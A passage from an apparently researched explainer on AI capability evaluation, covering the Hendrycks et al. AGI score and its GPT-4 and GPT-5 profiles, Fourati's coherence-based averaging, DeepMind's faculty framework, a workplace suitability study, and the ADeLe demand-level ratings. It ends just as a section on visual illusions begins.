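Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the CHC researcher Kevin McGrew, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains based on CHC theory, each worth 10 points out of 100. They give reasoning no extra weight because reasoning tests, which are good predictors of people's other scores, may not be good predictors of an AI's.

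Some human tests can be used on AI models almost unchanged. To test whether a model can discover a rule from examples, the team uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the shape that completes a pattern. The model gets two private sets of these puzzles, both as pictures and as written descriptions. In each format, it gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th.

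Memory tests needed more adaptation. A chat model can repeat a story from earlier in a conversation because the text is still part of its input. Tests of long-term memory storage therefore require the model to answer questions about the story in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences and with tools such as internet search switched off.

Many of the pass marks, however, are scores on ordinary AI benchmarks. A model can earn both points for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, the set of word problems that was probably contaminated. Hendrycks and colleagues require extra checks for memorization, such as rewording the questions. Still, their score is partly a composite index of existing benchmarks, grouped under headings from CHC theory.

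Pass marks can also hide progress. A model earns none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) unless its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so a model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would gain no points. A model just below several pass marks could also gain many points from a small improvement.

The definition describes the tasks in general terms and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it less vulnerable to saturation than a fixed benchmark, but two graders could reasonably give the same model different totals.

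### The profiles behind 27% and 57%

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published profiles of GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each domain has a maximum of 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain why an economy has two kinds of interest rate | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
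| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a video of a kitchen and say where the stove is | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
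| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech with background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key when a light flashes | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero in both because the version tested could not process images or sound. A third of the gain therefore reflects new kinds of input and output more than better thinking.

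The profile is also uneven within domains. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all four points for transcribing speech but none for hearing the separate sounds in a word. In working memory, it got full marks for text and one point out of four for images. In retrieval, all four of its points came from producing ideas and words quickly, and none from avoiding hallucinations.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a college degree. Full marks require top grades in advanced high-school exams in several subjects, competition-level mathematics and a score on Raven's matrices that only one person in ten reaches. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to a typical adult. Hendrycks and colleagues give no total for a real person, so readers can't tell how far below an ordinary graduate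 GPT-5 was.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Current models would probably get a different profile. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to discover an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The team relates this ability to the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored close to zero on these games in ARC Prize's tests, but GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. The mathematics score can't show similar progress, because GPT-5 already has full marks.

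### The objection to averaging

Adding up the domain scores allows strength in one domain to make up for weakness in another. A model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses the generalized mean, a formula that covers several kinds of average. With ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, it is

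Mₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p).

The exponent p determines how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still when the scores are uneven. With just two domains, a model scoring 0.9 and 0.1 would have averages of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18, while a model scoring 0.5 in both would get 0.50 on all three.

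For GPT-5, the ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. At p = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. The roots add up to about 7.0, so their average is 0.70 and the total score is 0.70², or 49%.

At p = 0, the total is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores, so the zero for memory storage would make the total zero. Fourati therefore replaces that zero with 0.000001. The other nine scores multiply to about 0.0073, and the tenth root of 0.0073 × 0.000001 is about 0.15, or 15%. At p = −1, the total is 10 divided by the sum of 1/s over the ten domains, where s is a domain's score. Memory storage adds 1/0.000001, or one million, to that sum, so the total is practically zero.

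Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's totals average about 45% over the positive values and almost zero over the negative ones, so its final score is about 23%. Fourati reports 24% because an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. GPT-4 scores 7%.

Fourati's measure penalizes a single zero very heavily. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90% but score only about 38% on this measure. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its coherence score would rise from 23% to about 54%. GPT-5's low coherence score is therefore due mostly to memory storage, and only a little to its other uneven results.

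The case for the penalty is that some abilities are bottlenecks. An assistant that forgets every conversation, for example, can't gradually learn a job. But a missing ability sometimes has good substitutes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they are expensive to run and fail on work that takes weeks. For a task that takes an hour, though, a long input may provide enough memory. How far one ability can replace another depends on the task, so no single value of p suits them all.

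The penalty also depends on how the test makers divide up the abilities. If they merged storage and retrieval into one memory domain with 20% of the weight, GPT-5 would score 20% in that domain and its ordinary average would still be 57%. But with no zero, its coherence score would more than double to about 49%. The tiny number that replaces zero also affects the coherence score. With a minimum of 1% per domain, the original profile would get about 36%.

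A zero in these profiles often means only that a model missed the pass mark, so multiplying by nearly zero treats a near miss as a complete absence of the ability. GPT-5's zero for storage is probably closer to a true zero than most, because the model can't update itself from one session to the next.

Fourati argues that the stricter score agrees better with difficult benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, closer to the stricter score of 24% than to 58%. But there is no reason for the percentage of puzzles solved to equal a percentage of human ability. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on the same puzzles, while Fourati's formula would give at most about 38% to a model that still scored zero for memory storage. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing both kinds of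 average.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also uses a profile of abilities, but compares AI models directly with people instead of setting pass marks. The ten abilities, called faculties, come from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

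This list differs a lot from the one based on CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat vision and hearing as separate domains, but this list combines them in a single faculty. General knowledge, storage and retrieval all come under memory. Speed is not a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, though DeepMind's researchers still want testers to measure it. They also list attention and metacognition as separate faculties. Averaging all the categories equally would therefore emphasize different strengths under each list, even if both teams had measured every ability perfectly.

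The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the items secret to avoid contamination and vary the format so that the result doesn't depend on one familiar type of question. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

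Percentiles relative to a human sample are easier to interpret than a score such as 7 points out of 10. If a system beats 80% of people at reasoning, 95% at memory and 30% at social cognition, readers can see that it is below the median person only at social cognition. A small improvement also raises a percentile slightly instead of adding a whole point. However, percentiles can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample.

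DeepMind's researchers say that a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Even if each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, only one person in 11 would. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a more even profile than most people.

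The researchers also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and developers often don't reveal how its parts work. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Including the tools could greatly change a model's profile. For example, a model that saves notes between sessions might do well on a memory test but score zero if the testers switched the notes off.

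The profiles in the paper show invented scores for three imaginary systems. To get the missing tests built, Google started a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data science contests, on March 17, 2026. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, the faculties with the largest gaps in existing benchmarks, according to Google's announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The prizes totaled $200,000, and Google planned to announce the winners on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, an "Optimizer Benchmark" for executive functions. Entrants could run their tests on leading AI models through the platform, but finding where those models fall in the distribution of human scores also requires giving each test to a representative sample of people.

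### Do the abilities that separate people also separate machines?

Both frameworks use research on the human mind to decide what to measure in machines. One reason is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. Another is that most work people might hand over to AI was designed around human abilities. For example, a system that can't plan will probably struggle with a long project, however it works internally.

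The list of abilities doesn't need to describe how machines work if the only question is whether a system can do everything people can. If most adults can remember yesterday's conversation and a system can't, the system lacks an ability that people have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* relies on this argument when it specifies what a system should be able to do without specifying how.

A profile is usually also meant to predict performance outside the test. Readers will expect a single score for "reasoning", for example, to apply to other reasoning tasks. The evidence for such predictions in humans is that people who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, but this may not be true of AI models. In Hou and colleagues' study, tasks for the same human ability were no more closely linked than other tasks, and in the clinical vision tests, models recognized objects well but perceived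 shapes poorly.

Giving each domain equal weight, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. It avoids assuming that reasoning matters most, but the decision to count reasoning as one domain, and vision and hearing as two, still comes from correlations among people's test scores. Models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on many others, but this doesn't show that models have the same broad abilities as people.

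An opposite and equally serious problem is that human tests can leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers test the skills on which applicants differ, and don't check whether they can keep track of objects or follow a conversation, because nearly all adults can. Factor analysis also misses abilities that don't vary between people, as the example of the ball behind the sofa shows. These shared abilities may be the ones that distinguish a useful machine from an unreliable one.

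Dhar and colleagues object to the whole approach because they think many intelligence tests for AI rest on the doubtful assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that a real, hidden property called intelligence produces the scores. They would keep only the aim of doing well across many tasks. As evidence, they show that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

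They also imagine three engineers who each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot across all three sports, and it learns to play them all. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", represented by a list of numbers, and fails because the three sports make incompatible demands.

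The example is a valid objection to using a fixed set of tasks, though the engineer who succeeds has the advantage of knowing about polo. It fails against hidden abilities, because a list of three numbers could contain the robot's skill at each sport. The sports' incompatible demands only make it unlikely that one number would be enough, so the objection is weaker against a profile of ten abilities than against a single intelligence score.

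The comparison with LMArena is also ambiguous, because voters may prefer an answer for its style. But it points to the right kind of test. A profile that describes real abilities should predict a system's performance on tasks that weren't used to create the profile, and predict it better than a single overall score does.

### Profiles and workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published a study that connects AI systems' ability profiles with work. They estimated profiles for six systems from Google and OpenAI, using about 19,500 benchmark questions. Two AI models, one of them among the six systems, had rated how much of each ability every question required (the next case covers such ratings). The researchers began with 18 abilities, dropped two because the raters disagreed about them, and combined the other 16 into eight groups because the same questions tended to require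 several abilities at once.

Separately, they asked 410 employees in six kinds of job what their work required. Each employee chose their five most important activities from a list of 18, such as solving problems, checking and building rapport. For each chosen activity, the employee then designed an imaginary "robot helper" by choosing its five most important abilities and dividing 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity was the geometric mean of its ability scores, weighted by these points.

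Suppose the employees give planning 60% of the weight for an activity and language 40%. On a scale where zero means no ability, a system with an estimated 4 in planning and 9 in language would have a suitability of 4^0.6 × 9^0.4, or about 5.5. A system with 9 in planning and 4 in language would have 9^0.6 × 4^0.4, or about 6.5. The second system would be the better choice for this activity, but the first would be better if the weights were reversed. A profile of capabilities could therefore help an employer choose a system for a particular activity, which a single score couldn't do.

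Such reversals were rare in the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash consistently came second. The six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, generally doing best on knowledge, language and social understanding and worst on planning actions and reasoning about objects. Employees also gave the most weight to largely the same abilities for nearly every activity, including planning, language and several kinds of memory. The clearest exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the middle group.

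An employer choosing among these six systems would therefore have learned little more from the profiles than from an overall ranking. This may be because all six are language models from two companies and most of the questions were in text. The profiles might be more useful for choosing between a language model and a robot, or between an AI system and a person. Unlike an overall ranking, they could also help an employer decide which activities to try automating first.

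The choice of average mattered much less here than it did for GPT-5's AGI score. When the researchers varied the exponent p over a wide range, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place on only one activity, administrative work, and only at an extreme setting. None of the six systems had a zero like GPT-5's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large advantage in planning and cognitive control.

The employees' answers may also underestimate the importance of abilities that everyone shares. Employees seldom chose spatial reasoning, metacognition or object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). Prunty and colleagues suspect that people overlook these abilities because they use them without noticing. Yet object permanence was the systems' weakest ability, so a warehouse manager who gave it no points would get a suitability score that left out a serious weakness.

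The researchers did not check the suitability scores against how well any system did the work. Their method recovered the abilities of simulated systems well, but they had set those abilities themselves, and the test doesn't show that the abilities matter on the job. The scores show which system is the better match for an activity but don't give a probability of success, so the best of six could still fail. To predict success, Prunty and colleagues propose rating the demands of workplace tasks on the same scale as the benchmark questions, so that an employer could compare what a task requires with what a system can do.

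## Rating what each test question demands

Prunty and colleagues used demand levels to build their ability profiles. A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability a benchmark question requires. Prunty had earlier helped develop ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that uses these ratings to explain a model's benchmark results and predict whether it will answer a new question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first described ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

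A model's average score on a test doesn't show how its chance of success varies from question to question. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics contest. Someone who knows only that score would have to give R1 the same 79.8% chance on the easiest problem and the hardest. A better prediction requires information about the problem as well as the model.

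### Eighteen scales and a rater

The researchers did not write new test questions. They took questions from ordinary benchmarks and rated each one on 18 scales.

| Group | What the scales rate |
|---|---|
| Mental abilities (11) | Attention; understanding language; expressing ideas; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
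| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level from 0, for items that don't require the ability, to 5+, for level 5 and above. The rubric also gives three sample items for each level. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

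The full collection has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, all in text and mostly from research published in 2024. Eighteen ratings per item come to 289,944, far too many to do by hand, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of items separately, then settled on joint ratings through the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments after seeing one another's. The researchers measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect, 0 is what random ratings would produce, and 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 for the five people's separate ratings and 0.86 between GPT-4o's ratings and the joint ratings. These results show that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people do, but not that its ratings are correct. Zhou and colleagues say that no true level exists to compare the ratings with, so they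 also judge them by how well they predict models' success.

### From ratings to an ability score

To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers group the questions by their level on the scale for that ability and find the share the model answers correctly at each level. They leave out questions with a higher level on any other scale. A model might fail a question that requires level 2 science and level 4 logic because of the logic, so the failure would be poor evidence about its knowledge of science.

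They then fit the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch AI, using the demand level as the difficulty and the model's ability as the capability. The curve falls as the demand level rises, and the ability score is the demand level at which the model gets half the items right. Unlike Epoch's capability scores, a model's ability score depends only on that model's answers.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the slope were 1, its chance of success would be 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. The model correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 items used to fit this curve. If the 699 hardest items were each repeated 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

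Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with four abilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model is predicted to fail because its second ability is two levels below what the item requires. Its high third ability doesn't help, because the item requires little of it. To make success more likely, a developer could improve the second ability, or a user could find a version of the task that requires less of it.

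### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

A test question can be easy or hard for reasons that have little to do with the ability it tests. Zhou and colleagues rate three such factors separately.

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or websites. The four-card problem that GPT-3 solved in its familiar form would rate low, because so many psychology texts include it. The rater can't see a model's training data, though, so the rating is only an informed guess about contamination.

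Volume is how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the question, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a question contains ten additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such questions (0.95¹⁰), even though each addition is easy.

Unguessability is the percent chance that someone who guesses or follows obvious cues will be wrong. A question with four answer options scores 75, and a good open question scores 100. Unguessability isn't one of the 18 scales because it describes the question's format.

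### What the benchmarks require

Zhou and colleagues examine whether benchmarks are sensitive and specific. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and specific if they require little of other abilities. A benchmark based on Chinese civil service exams is meant to test logical reasoning, but it lacks specificity because its items also require a good deal of nearly every other ability on the list. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, lack sensitivity because their items cover only a narrow range of levels.

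In a 2026 blog post, the ADeLe Team gave 14 of the benchmarks a validity percentage. The figures match the number of scales that a benchmark is said to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it is said to measure, does measure, or both. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest, at 40%, followed by the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH at 33%. Nine benchmarks got 0%, including sets of questions from the LSAT and SAT admission tests. The percentage depends heavily on how someone translates a label like "data analysis" into the 18 scales, so 0% is better evidence of a poor label than of a useless test.

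The ratings also help with the dispute over whether language models can reason. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discuss a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It scored close to the maximum on the school word problems in GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of a contest benchmark called OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the harder half. GSM8K's items are at the low end of the reasoning scales, while most in the harder half of OlymMATH are at level 4. A single ability curve fits both the highest and lowest of these scores, although one could cite the highest as evidence that the model can reason and the lowest as evidence that it can't.

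Harder benchmarks don't always require more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder selection from the science benchmark GPQA, but its questions mainly require more knowledge, and their reasoning levels are slightly lower. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. In the ratings, adding discs mostly increases the volume, while the reasoning levels stay roughly between 2 and 4, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the breakdown to volume. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models can't reason at all. But following a plan correctly over hundreds of moves is part of what many people mean by reasoning, and people with long tasks need models that can do it.

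### How 15 models compare

The researchers tested six OpenAI models, five of Meta's Llama 3 models and four reasoning models from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models were distilled, meaning that developers had trained small models on the output of a much larger one. The table shows the size of each Meta and DeepSeek model, in billions of parameters, and the share of all 16,108 items it answered correctly.

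| Llama 3 | Correct | DeepSeek (distilled) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 1.5 | 35.3% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 7 | 55.5% |
| 11 | 46.3% | 14 | 69.8% |
| 90 | 64.5% | 32 | 74.8% |
| 405 | 68.3% | | |

The largest DeepSeek model beat a Llama model more than 12 times its size, but the ability profiles show that it wasn't better at everything. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, and small and distilled models knew less. Reasoning models were stronger in logic, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, even at 7 billion parameters, although only about 300 items test that ability. The DeepSeek models were built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so some of their advantage over Llama may not come from reasoning training.

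Adding parameters also helped less as the models grew. Going from 11 to 90 billion parameters raised Llama's score by 18 points, but going from 90 to 405 billion raised it by only 4. Saturation can flatten a benchmark average, but the two largest models were also close together on nearly all the ability scales.

### Predicting single answers

For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether the model would answer an item correctly. The inputs were the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared this method with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest given an average of numerical codes for the words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to make the predictions.

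The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly picked question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word codes | Trained Llama |
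|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama did as well as the demand levels, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the random forest. On new benchmarks, the demand levels did clearly better, while the word codes did slightly worse than a coin toss. The probabilities based on demand levels were off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 11 to 12 for the other methods.

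A score of 0.75 still leaves many errors, and the predictions were least reliable for reasoning models, which have since become standard. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1.

*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. On new tasks, the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.84. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

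Success on these benchmarks depends a lot on how familiar, long and guessable the questions are. A predictor that used only these three confounders (atypicality, volume and unguessability) scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. A predictor without them scored 0.83 and 0.73, almost as well as the full version, partly because long and unusual questions also tend to require more of the other abilities.

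The ADeLe Team compares volume with the approach of METR, a research organization that measures how long tasks take people and reports the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR's times come from real work, while a language model estimates ADeLe's. The team argues that many dimensions explain and predict results better than one.

A separate group used the ratings to test models on fewer items. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate benchmark items on 16 of the scales, grouped items with similar ratings, and tested models on one item from each group. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 0.25% of the items were enough to estimate a model's full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Other methods choose items by analyzing many earlier models' answers, so they can't be used on a new benchmark. The accuracy of the *Scales++* estimates is good evidence that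 the ratings contain useful information about the items, though it doesn't show whether each scale measures the ability it is named after.

### How much depends on the rater

GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test. If it tended to give low ratings to questions it could answer, its results would look more predictable than they are. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3. The average AUROC on familiar tasks hardly changed, and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict. With a much smaller rater, Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings also changed little when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions.

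Human and GPT-4o ratings of an individual question can still differ widely. One question asked for the results of fertilization and offered ten technical-sounding options. The human raters gave it level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, and GPT-4o gave it level 4. Either rating is defensible, because the subject is arguably natural science but also matters in medicine.

Zhou and colleagues expect ratings to improve as language models do. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* They had language models judge the difficulty of items of known difficulty from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled to identify the hard items, and the advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A stronger model may rate most questions as easy because it can answer them easily.

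ADeLe's rubrics give raters more guidance than a request to judge overall difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, a predictor based on those ratings scored 0.73 on familiar tasks, well below the 0.84 for the full set of ADeLe ratings. The gap was smaller on new benchmarks, 0.70 against 0.75, so a single rough judgment of difficulty could account for most of the predictive ability there. ADeLe's ratings improve the predictions somewhat, but their main advantage is that they can help explain why a model will fail.

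### Scales chosen in advance

The 18 scales come from the researchers' reading of human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and another team could have chosen different ones. The ADeLe Team replies that the usual alternative, factor analysis, gives unstable results for AI because the set of models keeps changing. One study found three underlying abilities in language models, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that all the models share or all lack, a limit that applies to people too, and scales chosen in advance avoid both problems.

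The team also says that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers then check which ones predict results. The data partly support this. Merging the scales into 11 broader ones left the AUROC on new benchmarks at about 0.75, and keeping only the six most useful lowered it to 0.74. But two older classification schemes, one based on educational goals and the other on kinds of writing task, did much worse. Because the merged and reduced sets predicted about as well as the full set, good predictions are weak evidence for these particular 18 scales.

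Items rated at a higher level on a scale should be harder. Among items whose highest level was on the scale being checked, this was true for 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small number of suitable items, but until they add more, a model's spatial ability score is hard to interpret.

The levels are also meant to correspond to human performance. According to the supplement, level 2 means that a random group of 100 people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who could answer, but a group of ten would not. This implies that fewer than about 26% of people could solve a level 2 item, since 1 − 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.95. Yet both the human raters and GPT-4o gave level 2 for formal knowledge to a question that asks how long a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long becomes when it is enlarged to 10 cm wide. Surely more than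 a quarter of adults who have finished school could work out that the answer is 15 cm.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes to set the levels from data. It starts with items for which researchers know the share of people who answered correctly. A language model then adjusts that share to estimate p, the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. The difficulty is −log(p). With base-10 logarithms, an item that 10% of people could answer would be level 1, and one that 1% could answer would be level 2. This gives the levels a clearer meaning, but p is still a language model's estimate.

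### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

In the example with four abilities, the prediction of failure assumes that the model's strengths can't make up for its weak second ability. This assumption is reasonable for a question that depends on an obscure fact, which the model can't work out by reasoning. But a model that can't recall a formula may be able to derive it.

The supplement includes a simple predictor that works under either assumption. It converts the difference between each ability and demand into a chance of success, then combines the chances with the generalized mean, the formula Fourati used for AGI scores. With a slope of 1, the chances in the example are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, their geometric mean is 52%, and the lowest is 12%. Only a rule close to taking the lowest chance would clearly predict failure.

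Zhou and colleagues tried three exponents. The best was 0.25, which falls between the geometric mean and the ordinary average and would give 57% in the example. Its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for each of the others. This suggests that strengths can partly make up for weaknesses, but the differences are too small to be conclusive. The random forest doesn't need a fixed rule because it can learn from the data which combinations lead to failure.

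The ability scores also become less accurate when items require several abilities at once, as the supplement acknowledges, and few benchmark items require only one. Suppose an item requires level 4 in three abilities, and a model has an independent 70% chance of meeting each demand. It will succeed only 34% of the time (0.7³), and the failures will lower all three ability scores. Leaving out items that demand a higher level of another ability doesn't prevent this, because the three demands are equal.

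### Stronger models and harder items

The strongest of the 15 models was o1, from late 2024, which answered 84% of the items correctly. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. The method can be applied to these newer models, but the published profiles don't show what they can do.

Zhou and colleagues say that their scales don't saturate, because the levels have no upper limit. But their set of items can saturate, since it has few at level 5. The curve for quantitative reasoning has 51 items at that level, the one for understanding other minds has 13, and the one for expressing ideas has one. If a current model answered 95% of the items correctly at every level, its curve would have to fall to 50% somewhere above level 5, but the results couldn't show where. The researchers always add an imaginary score of zero at level 20, so the model's estimated ability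 would depend largely on that assumption.

The researchers propose adding harder items and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 and above, which raters would apply only to items already at 5+. This would keep the old ratings usable, but the new ones would be harder to check because few people could judge how much reasoning a level 8 problem requires. The researchers also hope to rate features related to safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on ADeLe to study propensities, or how a model tends to behave and not just what it can do.

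## Visual illusions shown to AI models

In ADeLe, a wrong answer is a sign that a question demanded more than the model could do. With visual illusions, the particular mistake matters more, because most people misjudge the same picture in the same direction, which is a clue to how human vision works.

### The Müller-Lyer arrows

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of the same length. One ends in ordinary arrowheads. The other ends in arrowheads that point inward, so their fins spread out beyond the ends of the line. The second line looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both.

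*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) compares illusions to error messages, which can teach a programmer more than a passing test. People evidently judge a line's length partly by what surrounds it, even when they know the surroundings are misleading. Judging by context usually works well. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars lie between lines that converge like railway tracks. The brain treats the converging lines as a sign of depth, so the bar that seems farther away looks longer. In a real scene it would be longer, because a distant object has to be larger than a near one to take up the same space in the eye.

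Ullman argues that illusions are useful for studying machines because a system that could have learned many ways of seeing, but makes the same mistakes as people, may have learned to process images in a similar way. This assumes that the mistake comes from how the system processes the picture. A vision-language model has probably also read about the Müller-Lyer arrows, so it could recognize them and repeat what it has read.

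### Two meanings of "correct"

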